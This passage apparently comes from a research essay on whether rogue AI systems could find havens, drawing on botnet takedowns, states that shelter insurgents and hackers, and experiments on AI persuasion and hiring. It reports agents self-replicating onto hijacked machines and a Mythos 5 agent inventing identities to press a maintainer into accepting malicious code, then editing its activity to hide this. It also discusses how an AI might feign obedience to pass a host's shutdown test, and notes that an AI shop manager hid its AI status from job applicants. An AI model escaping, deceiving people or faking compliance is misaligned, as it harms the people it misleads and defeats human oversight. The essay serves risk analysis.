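Emotet was larger, and it came back after police disrupted it. Its operators infected computers and charged other criminals for access to them. Police spent nearly two years mapping its servers before they struck on 26 January 2021, according to WiredGov's *NCA in international takedown of notorious malware Emotet* (2021). Emotet had infected about 1.6 million computers in the previous ten months. Police replaced the malware on Emotet's own servers with a harmless file, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber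 Operation*. Infected computers downloaded the file as a routine update, and it cut them off from the criminals. Bitsight's *Emotet Botnet Rises Again* reports that a further update on 25 April removed the remaining infections.

Ukrainian police searched properties and identified two suspects, according to OCCRP's *Europol* (2021). But Emotet had also installed other gangs' malware, including TrickBot. On 14 November 2021, about nine and a half months after the takedown, Emotet returned with TrickBot's help. Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* reported that, according to the security firm AdvIntel, the operators of the Conti ransomware had a large part in Emotet's return.

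Emotet was much smaller after its return. Black Lotus Labs' *Emotet Redux* (2022) counted about 130,000 infected computers from then until early March 2022, about 8% of the earlier total, though over a shorter period. The number of infections did not grow much until January. Police had removed almost every infection they could reach, but TrickBot, a partner's network, survived and could supply new ones. Its role was roughly that of the haven for exposed copies in the earlier model.

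### How quickly illegal services return

The best measurements of recovery concern websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops working. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) covers two rounds of police seizures of these sites. It combines data on visits to the seized sites with millions of attack records, the services' own published figures, and messages on forums and Telegram. Some of the researchers had helped the police monitor and rank the services beforehand.

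On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized the web addresses of the 48 largest services, about half of those operating, and police arrested seven people. Twenty-five services returned, typically within 19 hours. In May 2023 police seized 11 services, including nine that had come back after the first round, and all 11 returned, typically within 42 hours.

The new sites had 80–90% fewer visitors than the old ones, and some operators left the business for good. The first round cut attacks worldwide by 20–40%, but for no more than about six weeks, and the second had little effect. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) found from network data that an earlier seizure of 15 services in December 2018 also reduced attack traffic only temporarily.

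| Target | Police action | Arrests | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gameover Zeus, up to 1 million computers | 2014 | Alleged leader charged, not caught | None in the Justice Department's later account |
| 15 attack services | December 2018 | Three | Attack traffic recovered within weeks |
| Emotet, about 1.6 million computers | January 2021 | Two suspects identified | Back after nine and a half months, much smaller |
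| 48 attack services | December 2022 | Seven | 25 back, typically within 19 hours |
| 11 attack services | May 2023 | Not stated | All back, typically within 42 hours |

What the police took seems to matter more than the number of arrests, which does not explain these differences. Police gained control of the system that sent commands to infected computers in the Gameover Zeus and Emotet cases, but mostly took web addresses from the attack services, whose operators could replace them within hours. Five cases are too few to prove this, and the targets also differed in other ways.

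The figures also cast doubt on the earlier example of twenty small hosts, which gave the authorities a 95% chance of closing each one. Only 23 of the 48 services (48%) in the first round stayed closed. At that rate, the chance that all twenty hosts would stay closed is about one in 2.4 million, assuming each closure is independent of the others.

Vu and colleagues also found that some customers' software went on sending orders to seized services for months. One user's account repeatedly requested three-hour attacks on the same few targets. Apparently nobody had noticed the service was gone. A forgotten AI agent could likewise keep working, but it might also find a new supplier.

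### What a gang would want from an AI

A gang could profit from an AI by charging it rent, using it in the gang's own crimes, or threatening to release it unless somebody paid. MaxiDed's accounts suggest that rent would be the least attractive option, since its owners earned far more from the illegal service they ran themselves than from rent. A gang that controlled a capable model would probably use it for fraud or extortion.

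A successful ransomware group is a more plausible host for a large model than a bulletproof hosting company, because extortion could pay for the hardware. Cryptolocker, a ransomware program linked to the Gameover Zeus gang, collected more than $27 million in its first two months, according to one estimate cited by the Justice Department. The criminal firm's hall described in the previous section would need servers worth $30–60 million. The entire revenue of MaxiDed, a bulletproof host, over seven years would have bought only about 11 AI servers at $300,000 each.

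The gang would have to weigh this income against the attention a rogue AI would bring. Emotet drew police from eight countries, and a system that alarmed governments as well as banks would probably draw more. MaxiDed's merchants avoided some business for similar reasons. Just before the takedown, only 354 of 2,921 abuse-friendly offers allowed the riskiest activity, even though merchants could charge the most for it.

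The gang and the AI could also cheat each other, and neither could go to court. The gang could take the AI's earnings and then cut off its power. The AI could empty the gang's accounts, or record the gang's crimes and threaten to send the evidence to the police. Criminals also take this risk with human partners, but those partners, unlike an AI, can go to prison.

Most of this concerns an AI that a gang uses as a tool. The agent that Symantec captured in 2026 is an example. The criminals behind it gave it wide freedom but did not host a large model themselves. A gang can change such a tool's instructions or switch it off when it stops making money.

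Sheltering an AI with its own aims is different because the gang cannot count on it to obey. The AI might cooperate while it needs the gang's servers and leave when it finds better ones. The gang might not notice when the AI stops cooperating. For example, it could give an agent its own money and a general instruction to earn more, and later discover that the agent had rented other servers.

The two cases also call for different police work. If the AI is only a tool, arresting the people who give it orders may be enough, as long as nobody else has a copy. If it has its own aims, arrests remove some of its helpers, but it could keep running for weeks on a server rented in advance, as MaxiDed's were, even after everyone who set it up was in jail.

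### Differences between botnets and AI models

A large model needs much scarcer hardware than ordinary criminal software. Emotet's operators, who ran several hundred servers, spent almost $500,000 on infrastructure in two years, according to Vumetric's *European Authorities Disrupt Emotet* (2021). The same money would buy one or two servers able to hold a one-terabyte model, and hijacked home computers could not easily make up for the shortage of servers.

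The need for specialized hardware should slow a large model's recovery after a raid. The operators of attack services could return within hours because almost any server would do. A large model's helpers would first have to find another machine with eight suitable chips, and fewer companies rent those than rent ordinary servers. Moving the model would not be the main delay, since copying one terabyte at one gigabit per second takes a little over two hours. Small models could move much more freely, so the record of botnets is a better guide to how they would recover.

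A capable AI might also recover faster than Emotet because it would not have to wait for its developers. People had to bring Emotet back, with different encryption and other changes. An AI could in principle rewrite its own software, find another host and negotiate the price itself. Until models can do all of this unaided, a gang could do the difficult steps for them.

The methods that worked against botnets may also work less well against rogue AIs. Computers infected with Emotet accepted the police file because they installed whatever Emotet's servers sent. If copies of an AI took no orders from a central server, police would have no such server to seize. Copies that did take such orders might still notice an unusual instruction and ignore it. In either case, police would have to find the machines one by one, which they did not have to do for Emotet's 1.6 million infected computers.

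## Comparative studies of states that shelter armed groups and hackers

Police could raid MaxiDed and CyberBunker because the governments controlling the territory wanted them closed. No government is known to have protected a rogue AI, so the closest evidence comes from states that sheltered rebels, terrorists and criminal hackers. The political scientist Idean Salehyan found that most rebel groups since 1945 have operated from neighbouring countries, according to The North Texan, his university's magazine.

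### Insurgencies with and without a sanctuary

*How Insurgencies End*, a RAND study by Connable and Libicki (2010), compared 89 insurgencies using a questionnaire that nine researchers filled in. The researchers recorded whether the insurgents had a sanctuary in another country, meaning a fairly secure area where they could rest, train and plan, and whether the host provided it voluntarily. Hosts that merely tolerated the insurgents counted as voluntary. A host was involuntary if it had no great wish to shelter them and could not stop them. The researchers recorded separately whether any state sponsored the insurgents and whether that sponsorship ended.

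| What the insurgents had | Cases | Government won | Insurgents won | Mixed result or still fighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sanctuary abroad | 29 | 13 (45%) | 3 (10%) | 13 |
| Involuntary sanctuary | 14 | 3 (21%) | 3 (21%) | 8 |
| Voluntary sanctuary | 46 | 12 (26%) | 20 (43%) | 14 |
| No outside support | 22 | 12 (55%) | 1 (5%) | 9 |
| Support from private groups only | 15 | 5 (33%) | 4 (27%) | 6 |
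| State support that ended | 20 | 8 (40%) | 2 (10%) | 10 |
| State support that continued | 32 | 3 (9%) | 19 (59%) | 10 |

Governments defeated 45% of the insurgencies that had no sanctuary and 25% of those that had one. An unwilling host seems to have protected insurgents about as well as a willing one, but insurgents with a willing host won twice as often as those whose host could not remove them. If the same held for rogue AIs, an AI might survive in a state too weak to remove it, but it would need an active sponsor to gain power.

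That comparison rests on only 14 cases of involuntary sanctuary, so it would change if a few of them had ended differently. RAND suggests a rough rule of ignoring differences of less than about 20 percentage points, and the differences here are barely above that. The gap between continued and withdrawn state support is much larger, and Connable and Libicki describe the effect of withdrawal as one of their most robust findings.

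Even so, they warn that the figures show correlation and not necessarily causation. States may prefer to back groups that were going to win anyway, and may abandon those already losing. A group that wins quickly also gives its sponsor little time to change its mind. Sanctuary and support tend to come together, so their effects are hard to separate. Of the 14 groups with an involuntary host, five had no outside support and three had only a little. The answers also depend on the judgement of researchers who already knew how most of the wars had ended.

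The Greek civil war shows how hard it is to isolate one cause of an insurgency's defeat. Communist insurgents got weapons from Yugoslavia and retreated there whenever the Greek army drove them from the mountains. In July 1949 Yugoslavia's leader, Tito, closed the border because the Greek communists had sided with the Soviet Union in its quarrel with him. The war ended within months, even though Albania still offered the insurgents some shelter. But by then the Greek army had roughly doubled in size and improved greatly, and the insurgents had begun to defend fixed positions, which favored the army.

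The Greek insurgents lost their haven because of a dispute between two outside powers, not because Greece persuaded Tito to close it. A rogue AI might similarly lose its host through a change of alliance unrelated to AI.

An insurgency can resume after losing its haven. In the 1980s Thailand persuaded Malaysia to stop sheltering Malay Muslim insurgents, and within a few years their organizations had largely collapsed. Violence returned around 2001, which RAND attributes to the Thai government's failure to address the underlying grievances. A rogue AI could return without popular grievances or new recruits if somebody had kept its weights.

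### Sponsors that cannot control what they support

A sponsor can rarely observe everything an armed group does with its help. This is a principal–agent problem, in which one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent) that has its own interests and knows more about its own actions. *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations* (Salehyan, 2010) uses the problem to explain how states deal with foreign rebels. Of 285 rebel groups active since 1945, 134 had an explicit or widely accepted link with a foreign government, and another 30 had an alleged one. Sixty-six countries had supported at least one group.

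States delegate fighting to rebels because this spares their own soldiers and draws weaker objections from other governments than an invasion would, partly because it is harder to say who is responsible. If a rogue AI attacked its host state's enemies, the host could similarly deny responsibility by claiming that it had no control over the AI, which might be true.

Delegation can fail in two ways. In adverse selection, the sponsor chooses a group that turns out to be incompetent or unreliable. In agency slack, the group neglects the work or uses the sponsor's help for its own purposes. Jordan hosted Palestinian fighters in the 1960s, and some of them launched unauthorized raids on Israel, which struck back at Jordan. They also set up checkpoints and collected taxes as if they were the government. After one group landed hijacked airliners in Jordan against the government's wishes, Jordan moved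 to expel the fighters in September 1970.

Rwanda fared worse when it armed and supplied Laurent Kabila's rebellion in neighbouring Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of Congo, hoping for a friendly government there. Kabila won, expelled his Rwandan advisers and went on arming Rwanda's enemies. Once he controlled the country, Rwanda had little to threaten him with.

According to Salehyan, sponsors have three main ways to limit these risks:

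- **Selection.** They can inspect a group before supporting it. In the mid-1960s Cuba sent Che Guevara to help Kabila, and Guevara advised against backing him.
- **Monitoring.** They can send advisers to the field, or wait for civilians and aid organizations to complain.
- **Punishment.** They can expel the group, arrest its leaders or cut off its supplies. Some sponsors give rebels enough to keep fighting but too little to win, so that the rebels still fear being abandoned.

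A host could use all three on an AI, through the tests, inspections and chip rationing described earlier. Punishment would be the weakest of the three if the AI had copies in other countries.

Rebels with several sponsors have a similar advantage. Salehyan gives the example of UNITA, an Angolan rebel group that depended less on any one government because it had help from several. RAND, however, points out that UNITA received aid from at least a dozen governments, but none fully committed to it, and it lost. Similarly, a rogue AI with several half-hearted hosts might be very hard to eliminate but never have enough chips in one place to train a stronger successor.

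In *Agents of Destruction*, Byman and Kreps (2010) applied principal-agent theory to states that sponsor terrorists. They noted that people normally use the theory to improve how institutions work, but that the aim is different for an illicit partnership. A government trying to separate a host from a rogue AI would want to worsen the problems between them, for example by giving the host evidence that the AI was hiding copies from it. This would work only if the host believed the evidence, and the host might suspect a rival government of inventing it.

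### Why Syria gave up Öcalan and the Taliban kept bin Laden

Syria sheltered Abdullah Öcalan, the leader of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), for most of the party's war against Turkey. This gave Syria a way to pressure a stronger neighbour. In October 1998 Turkey massed troops near the border and threatened to use them. Syria made Öcalan leave and agreed to stop supporting the PKK. He looked for refuge in several countries, but none would keep him for long, and Turkish agents captured him in Kenya in February 1999.

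The Taliban faced similar demands to hand over Osama bin Laden after his organization, al-Qaeda, bombed two American embassies in August 1998. They kept refusing, even after United Nations sanctions and the attacks of 11 September 2001. The United States attacked Afghanistan that October, and the Taliban lost their last major city in December.

Several differences might explain the two decisions. Syria used Öcalan to influence Turkey, and he stopped being useful once keeping him risked war. Bin Laden had closer personal and religious ties to the Taliban and had given them money and fighters. Syria also had an established state to lose and normal relations with many countries, while few governments recognized the Taliban. Two cases cannot show which difference mattered most, but they suggest that the same threat can work on a host that is using its guest but fail on one that feels obligated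 to him.

A government that rents computing power to an AI for money would probably behave more like Syria. One whose leaders believe the AI is their protector or a divine messenger might behave more like the Taliban.

Neither outcome settled the conflict. The PKK declared a ceasefire after Öcalan's capture but resumed fighting in 2004. Bin Laden escaped, and American forces did not kill him until 2011, in Pakistan. The Taliban also retreated to Pakistan, and by 2006 they had recovered enough to seize several districts of southern Afghanistan, according to RAND. They retook Kabul in 2021. Overthrowing a host government therefore does not guarantee the capture of the group it sheltered, and the ousted government may find a haven of its own.

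The comparison also makes expelling a rogue AI look easier than it would be. Öcalan was gone from Syria once he left, but an expelled AI could leave copies behind, with or without the host's knowledge.

### States and hackers

Some governments leave criminal hackers alone as long as the hackers are useful, or at least cause no trouble. REvil, a ransomware gang with members in Russia, is a good test of how firm this tolerance is. *Four members of REvil sentenced by Russian court* (2024), a commentary on the site DataBreaches, reports that Russia arrested members of the gang in January 2022 at the request of the United States, after President Biden had urged President Putin to act against hackers who attacked American targets. Eight people faced charges, according to SecurityWeek.

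Weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and observers wondered whether the prosecutions would continue. They continued slowly. In October 2024 a court sentenced four of the men to between four and a half and six years. The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025) reports that the other four each received five years in June 2025, but the court released them immediately because of the time they had already spent in custody. The men were convicted of trading stolen payment data and using malicious software, and the case did not cover REvil's best-known ransomware attacks. CyberScoop's *Russian court releases several REvil ransomware gang members* noted that the men's victims were mainly American.

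The men spent years in custody for crimes that mostly harmed foreigners, so this record does not fit the idea that Russia simply protects its hackers, but it does not show reliable cooperation either. The arrests followed a request from a president, and the courts decided what to punish and when to release people. If a foreign government asked Russia to shut down a rogue AI, Russia might similarly carry out a quick raid while relations were good, but give that government no say in what happened to the weights afterwards.

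North Korea goes further and employs hackers itself. The FBI blamed it for the theft of about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. At $300,000 for a server with eight chips, that would pay for 5,000 servers, or 40,000 chips, if the thieves could launder all of it and find a seller. The North Korean government has experience with stolen money, front companies and sanctions, which are the main things a rogue AI would need help with. But it has little tolerance for subordinates with their own plans, so it would have difficulty working with an AI that wanted to work for itself.

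### Why a government might host an AI, or refuse

In *Delegating Terror*, Berkowitz (2018) modelled the decision to sponsor terrorists as weighing strategic and political benefits against domestic and international risks. A government considering whether to shelter a rogue AI would face a similar trade-off, with more uncertainty about both the benefits and the risks.

The most obvious benefit is money or military strength. A poor state under sanctions could acquire the equivalent of thousands of skilled programmers and hackers without training any. However, openly available models may provide much of this legally within months, so the state would be taking a large risk for a temporary lead. The AI could also endanger its host, because it would run on the host's hardware, close to its ministries, banks and power stations. Kabila had to win a war before he could turn on Rwanda, but an AI that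 managed its host's military networks would already have access to them.

A government might also host an AI because it doesn't believe the warnings. It could see them as an attempt by American companies to recover stolen property, or by rich countries to stop others from catching up. Respected experts disagree about the danger, so it could easily find some who supported its view. But a model too weak to threaten anyone is probably not worth a serious quarrel with the United States or China. The most dangerous host is one that thinks the AI is both very capable and completely obedient.

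Other states might want the AI as a bargaining chip, offering to shut it down in return for aid, recognition, or an end to sanctions. Salehyan argues that a sponsor's bargaining strength depends on its control over the rebels, because the other side will make concessions only if the sponsor can stop the violence. A host would likewise be in a weak position if the AI had copies elsewhere that the host did not control. It also could not prove that it had deleted the weights, a problem rebel sponsors do not have. The states it bargained with would therefore offer less, and some might choose to attack instead.

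Deception differs from the other motives because the government does not know what it has agreed to. An AI could approach a ministry through a front company and offer cheap translation or tax software. The government has good reason to act once it learns the truth. But the warning may come from a foreign intelligence service it distrusts, and the officials who signed the contract may prefer not to investigate. If the software has become important by then, shutting it down would also interrupt the services it provides to the country.

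Finally, a government may be unable to act. In 2009, parts of the Pakistani state were reportedly still helping the Taliban while the army fought them, and government forces could not enter much of the border region where the Taliban operated. RAND describes Syria as variously supporting, allowing, overlooking and obstructing foreign fighters on their way to Iraq. An AI could benefit from similar divisions if a security service wanted to keep it and the rest of the government did not.

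A lawless region is less useful to a large AI than to an insurgent, because data centres need reliable electricity and cooling. Such a region could still hold small models or a stored copy of the weights. A government that wants to act but cannot may accept outside help. Salehyan, in *Transnational Insurgencies and the Escalation of Regional Conflict*, found that some neighbouring states came into conflict over cross-border violence while others cooperated successfully on border security.

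Past hosts mostly sheltered groups that were fighting somebody else. Syria could help the PKK, and Yugoslavia the Greek communists, without expecting to be attacked by them. The figures for rebels might be a fair guide to how many governments would want to shelter a rogue AI if it seemed to threaten only the host's rivals, but they would be too high if it threatened everyone, including its host.

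### When the host wants the model and not the fugitive

A government with a rogue AI seeking protection in one of its data centres could usually copy the weights, retrain the copy to follow its orders, and switch off the original. The history of armed groups is least helpful here, because Syria could not make a second Öcalan and order him to work for the Syrian army.

The earlier example of a host's profits shows why this might appeal to a government. In that example the AI brought in v = $2 billion a year, and losing control of the country would cost the host L = $100 billion. Now suppose that a retrained copy could earn a share c of the same income, with a smaller yearly chance q of seizing control. If p is the chance when the host also keeps the fugitive running, keeping it is worthwhile only if

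(1 − c)v > (p − q)L

If the copy earns 90% as much as the fugitive, keeping the fugitive adds just $200 million a year. The host should then keep the fugitive only if this raises the yearly risk by less than 0.2 percentage points. A host that can make an obedient copy therefore has far less reason to tolerate the original's disobedience.

The fugitive could try to make itself harder to replace. The weights contain what the model learned in training, but not necessarily the passwords it has stolen since, the keys to its cryptocurrency or the names of people who work for it. If it kept these in encrypted files or on machines abroad, the host would need its cooperation to use them, and so would want the fugitive as well as the model. A fugitive that had just escaped with only its weights would have almost nothing to bargain with.

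Copying also makes a handover less meaningful, because a host could publicly switch off the fugitive AI, collect a reward and secretly keep running its copy. It could also sell the weights to several other governments. In either case, the foreign governments that paid for the shutdown would have removed one rogue AI, but a state that had just deceived them would still have a powerful model.

A useful test of whether the host's copy is itself a rogue AI is whether it acts within the limits the host has set and stops when the host tells it to. The law alone can't settle the question, because a government can declare its own use of a stolen model lawful. A copy that passes the test is a stolen tool, even if the host uses it for terrible purposes, while one that fails is still a rogue AI, even if it works inside a government ministry.

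| What the host's copy does | What it is |
|---|---|
| Attacks another country on the host's orders and stops when told | A stolen tool |
| Does its assigned work but secretly sends copies of itself abroad | A rogue AI |
| Reinstalls itself after the host shuts it down | A rogue AI |
| Obeys the host while other copies of the same model run freely abroad | A stolen tool, although the copies abroad are rogue |
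| Chooses its own projects with the host's general permission | Unclear until the host tries to stop it |

The distinction matters to other countries because the host's leaders can shut down a tool if they choose to, but they may promise to shut down a rogue copy and be unable to do so.

A copy can also move from one category to the other. Retraining might not remove every aim the model had when it escaped, and a copy that expected to gain more freedom by waiting would behave like an obedient one. The host could learn something by ordering the copy to stop while engineers stood ready to cut the power, but a copy that was willing to wait would comply. A government making $2 billion a year from the system might not want to interrupt it for this test.

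## Experiments on whether AI systems can recruit people

A government might take in a rogue AI for reasons of its own. Most private helpers would have less to gain, so the AI would have to persuade, deceive or pay them. Researchers have tested how far AI systems get without human help, how well they persuade strangers and how they behave as employers. None of these experiments tested whether anyone would shelter a rogue AI.

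### What AI systems can do without help

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to break into another computer, copy a model onto it and start the copy. They counted an attempt as a success if the copy answered requests. They left refusals out of their success rates, and counting refusals as failures makes the rates much lower for some models.

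| Model | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, an open model | 33% | 27% |

The Claude and GPT agents copied an open model because they had no access to their own weights, while Qwen3.6-27B copied itself. In one trial, Qwen spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

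The researchers supplied all of these machines and gave each target one easy flaw and no defences. Even so, many attempts failed after the break-in. A larger Qwen model gained full control of the target in 64% of its attempts but produced a working copy in only 19%. Its success rate fell to 9% and then 6% when its copies had to attack further machines.

Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies they reviewed conflicted. But they covered models only up to mid-2025, and Claude's success rate in the Palisade Research test above rose more than tenfold between May 2025 and February 2026.

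The second International AI Safety Report listed cloud companies' identity checks among the remaining obstacles. The Palisade result shows a way around these checks, since a hijacked machine already has an owner who has passed any check. It does not show that AI systems can now pass the checks themselves. Hijacking may be enough for a model like Qwen3.6-27B, which ran on a single chip. A one-terabyte model would have to hijack a far more expensive machine, whose owner is more likely to notice. A large model would therefore have more reason to rent a machine, which would mean facing the identity check again.

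A single human helper could matter most at a step like this. Suppose an escape needs five steps, and the AI has a 90% chance of completing each of four of them but only a 2% chance of passing the identity check. Its overall chance is 0.9^4 × 0.02, or about 1.3%. If a person opens the account in their own name, raising the chance of passing that check to 90%, the overall chance rises to about 59%. If the same person instead made one of the easy steps certain, the overall chance would rise only to about 1.5%.

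### Persuading strangers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI and expert human persuaders. In its four experiments, 6,923 people recruited online held nearly 19,000 text conversations. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which paid for the study.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI or a human. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

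| Human persuaders | Their effect, in percentage points | The AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and earned bonuses for doing well. Before their second attempt, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. No human in the first two experiments had an estimated effect higher than the AI's average.

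The AI also won over more of the people who initially opposed the proposal. It persuaded 48% of them to support it, while the various groups of humans persuaded 24–34%. This is relevant to recruitment because few people start out wanting to help a rogue AI.

Much of the AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations containing more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants were poor at noticing when their partner made things up. A rogue AI could therefore persuade people with false claims, but it would need them to read a lot of text from a stranger.

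The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had discussed something unrelated, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more, an increase more than three times as large.

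The AI outperformed professional fundraisers, but the sum was tiny. The fundraisers' firm had earlier raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. Participants in the experiment were giving a well-known charity part of a bonus the researchers had just offered them, and they took no legal risk. Somebody who sheltered a rogue AI might have to break the law, spend thousands of pounds and lie to friends about it for months.

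The effects also faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to rate the policies again, five to ten months after the conversation. Among those who did, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate. One successful conversation would therefore be a poor basis for a haven. However, an AI running on someone's computer could talk to them every day, and the researchers did not test whether repeated conversations make the effect last.

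Hackenburg and colleagues note other limits. The participants had chosen to take part in paid surveys, and real strangers may not reply. Every conversation was in text, and the human persuaders had no existing relationship with the participants. An AI might do worse against a spouse or an old friend who urges the helper to stop.

Average effects are also the wrong measure for recruitment, because a rogue AI may need to influence only a few people strongly, rather than many people slightly as a campaign does. The sympathizer's server in the earlier example could run 18 tasks at once. If it used all of them for 14-minute conversations, it could hold about 1,850 a day. Even if only one conversation in 100,000 produced a serious helper, the AI would find one about every 54 days.

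But if one person in 1,000 reported the approach, the AI would face about 100 reports for every helper it found. It could reduce this number by starting with innocent conversation and asking for help only from people who seemed receptive. The ratio of helpers to informants therefore matters more than the AI's average effect on opinion, and these experiments did not measure that ratio.

### One maintainer's refusal

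In July 2026, AI agents tried to get help from people who had not agreed to take part in an experiment. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise across seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs (3%).

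In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and invented several identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

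The agent also tried to get other people, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code by sending them messages and files. One recipient was suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment. AISI found no real-world harm, but thought the agent had come close to succeeding in several cases.

The refusal shows that an ordinary check by a careful person can stop a capable agent that is lying. But one failed attempt is almost no evidence of how often this would happen, since the agent's success rate could statistically be anywhere from zero to about 95%. Maintainers are also unusually hard targets, because part of their job is to look for bad code. And an agent can try other maintainers after a refusal. If each independently had a 95% chance of refusing, an agent that approached 45 of them would have about a 90% chance of finding one who accepted.

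The agent sought the maintainer's unwitting help by requesting something routine and hiding the reason, so the case provides no evidence about whether people would help an AI after learning what it was. The agent also didn't have to maintain a lasting relationship, since a single approval would have been enough.

The 21% should not be read as the rate at which Mythos 5 would deceive people in normal use. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, though agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI does not know when, or how fully, the agent understood that its targets were real. Most of the 19 actions also came from one agent's sustained effort, so they were not independent.

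One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, along with instructions for using accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used those accounts. If agents can inherit accounts from each other, they might also inherit human contacts, and a person who helped one copy might soon hear from many.

### AI systems as employers

Paying people is a more familiar way to get their help than persuading them. The first well-documented trial was a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, run by a version of Claude that the staff called Claudius. The shop lost money at first. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that newer models and better tools largely eliminated the loss-making weeks, and the business expanded to New York and London. People still stocked the shelves, delivered the goods and approved purchases.

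Claudius was easy to fool. After an employee reported shoplifting, it tried to hire that employee as a security officer at $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was below California's minimum. Another employee convinced it, without evidence, that colleagues had voted for a particular name for its AI manager, which led it to announce that a member of staff was the new chief executive. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful caused many of these problems. A rogue AI with the same weakness would be bad at employing criminals, because they could persuade it to hand over its money.

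In 2026 Andon Labs, the company that helped to run the office shop, took a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna advertised jobs on Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes. Sometimes it revealed that it was an AI only when asked. Luna said that mentioning this in the advertisement would confuse candidates and put off good ones.

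Luna could therefore recruit people for ordinary work, but it managed them badly. In Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai*, one employee called his boss "a damn near non-entity". Luna lost the staff rota the day after the shop opened. It also forgot its own attendance rules and took no serious action against a worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts until Andon Labs told it to look up the rules. It then recommended dismissing the worker, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

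The shop had still not made a profit. When two visitors tried to buy mugs in June, Luna was offline and nobody had authorized the employee on duty to take payment. Workers in a haven would need to handle outages much better, because an offline AI needs somebody to restart it.

A café in Stockholm had similar problems. Its AI manager, Mona, ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven. According to Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas began displaying Mona's odder purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf.

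These trials show that people will take jobs from an AI and stay for months, but Andon Labs' role makes them weak evidence of what a rogue AI could do. The company formally employs the shop's workers and guarantees their pay and legal protection (Fortune, 2026). It also supplied the lease, the money and the bank card, which a rogue AI would have to get itself. The reports also don't include how many people Luna approached for each one who accepted, so they give no success rate for hiring.

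### Hiring through online marketplaces

Some websites now let software hire people directly. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an AI agent could use these sites to commit physical crimes through human workers, because the workers can drive, carry things and meet people. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 job listings on one such site, RentAHuman, two weeks after it launched in February 2026.

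At least 99 of the listings (33%) came through channels meant for software. One was for delivering an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, with the explanation "I need a body." The median pay was $25 per worker. A person could have been behind any of these listings, and workers had no way to tell, because the site labelled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 cases.

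Some listings offered money for help with the kind of step that is hardest for AI systems, such as completing identity checks on cryptocurrency exchanges or attending job interviews as somebody else. One offered $150 for each verified account on a financial platform. It attracted 35 applications, so at least some people seemed willing to consider lending their identity for a modest sum.

The preprint's figures on completed work conflict, however. Mehta and Deshkumar write that 97.4% of the listings were at least partly filled, but they also report that 55% were still open and that workers had filled only 0.8% of the available places. They give two totals for applications, about 30,000 and about 51,000. Either would mean more than two applications for each of the 12,049 places. The figures therefore suggest that many workers are willing, but they do not show how often an agent gets a job completed.

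One of the researchers also applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, and did the task as proof. Nobody accepted the application or paid. An AI that cheated workers this way could get some small jobs done without paying, but it would struggle to keep anyone for long.

### Workers who do not know what they are helping

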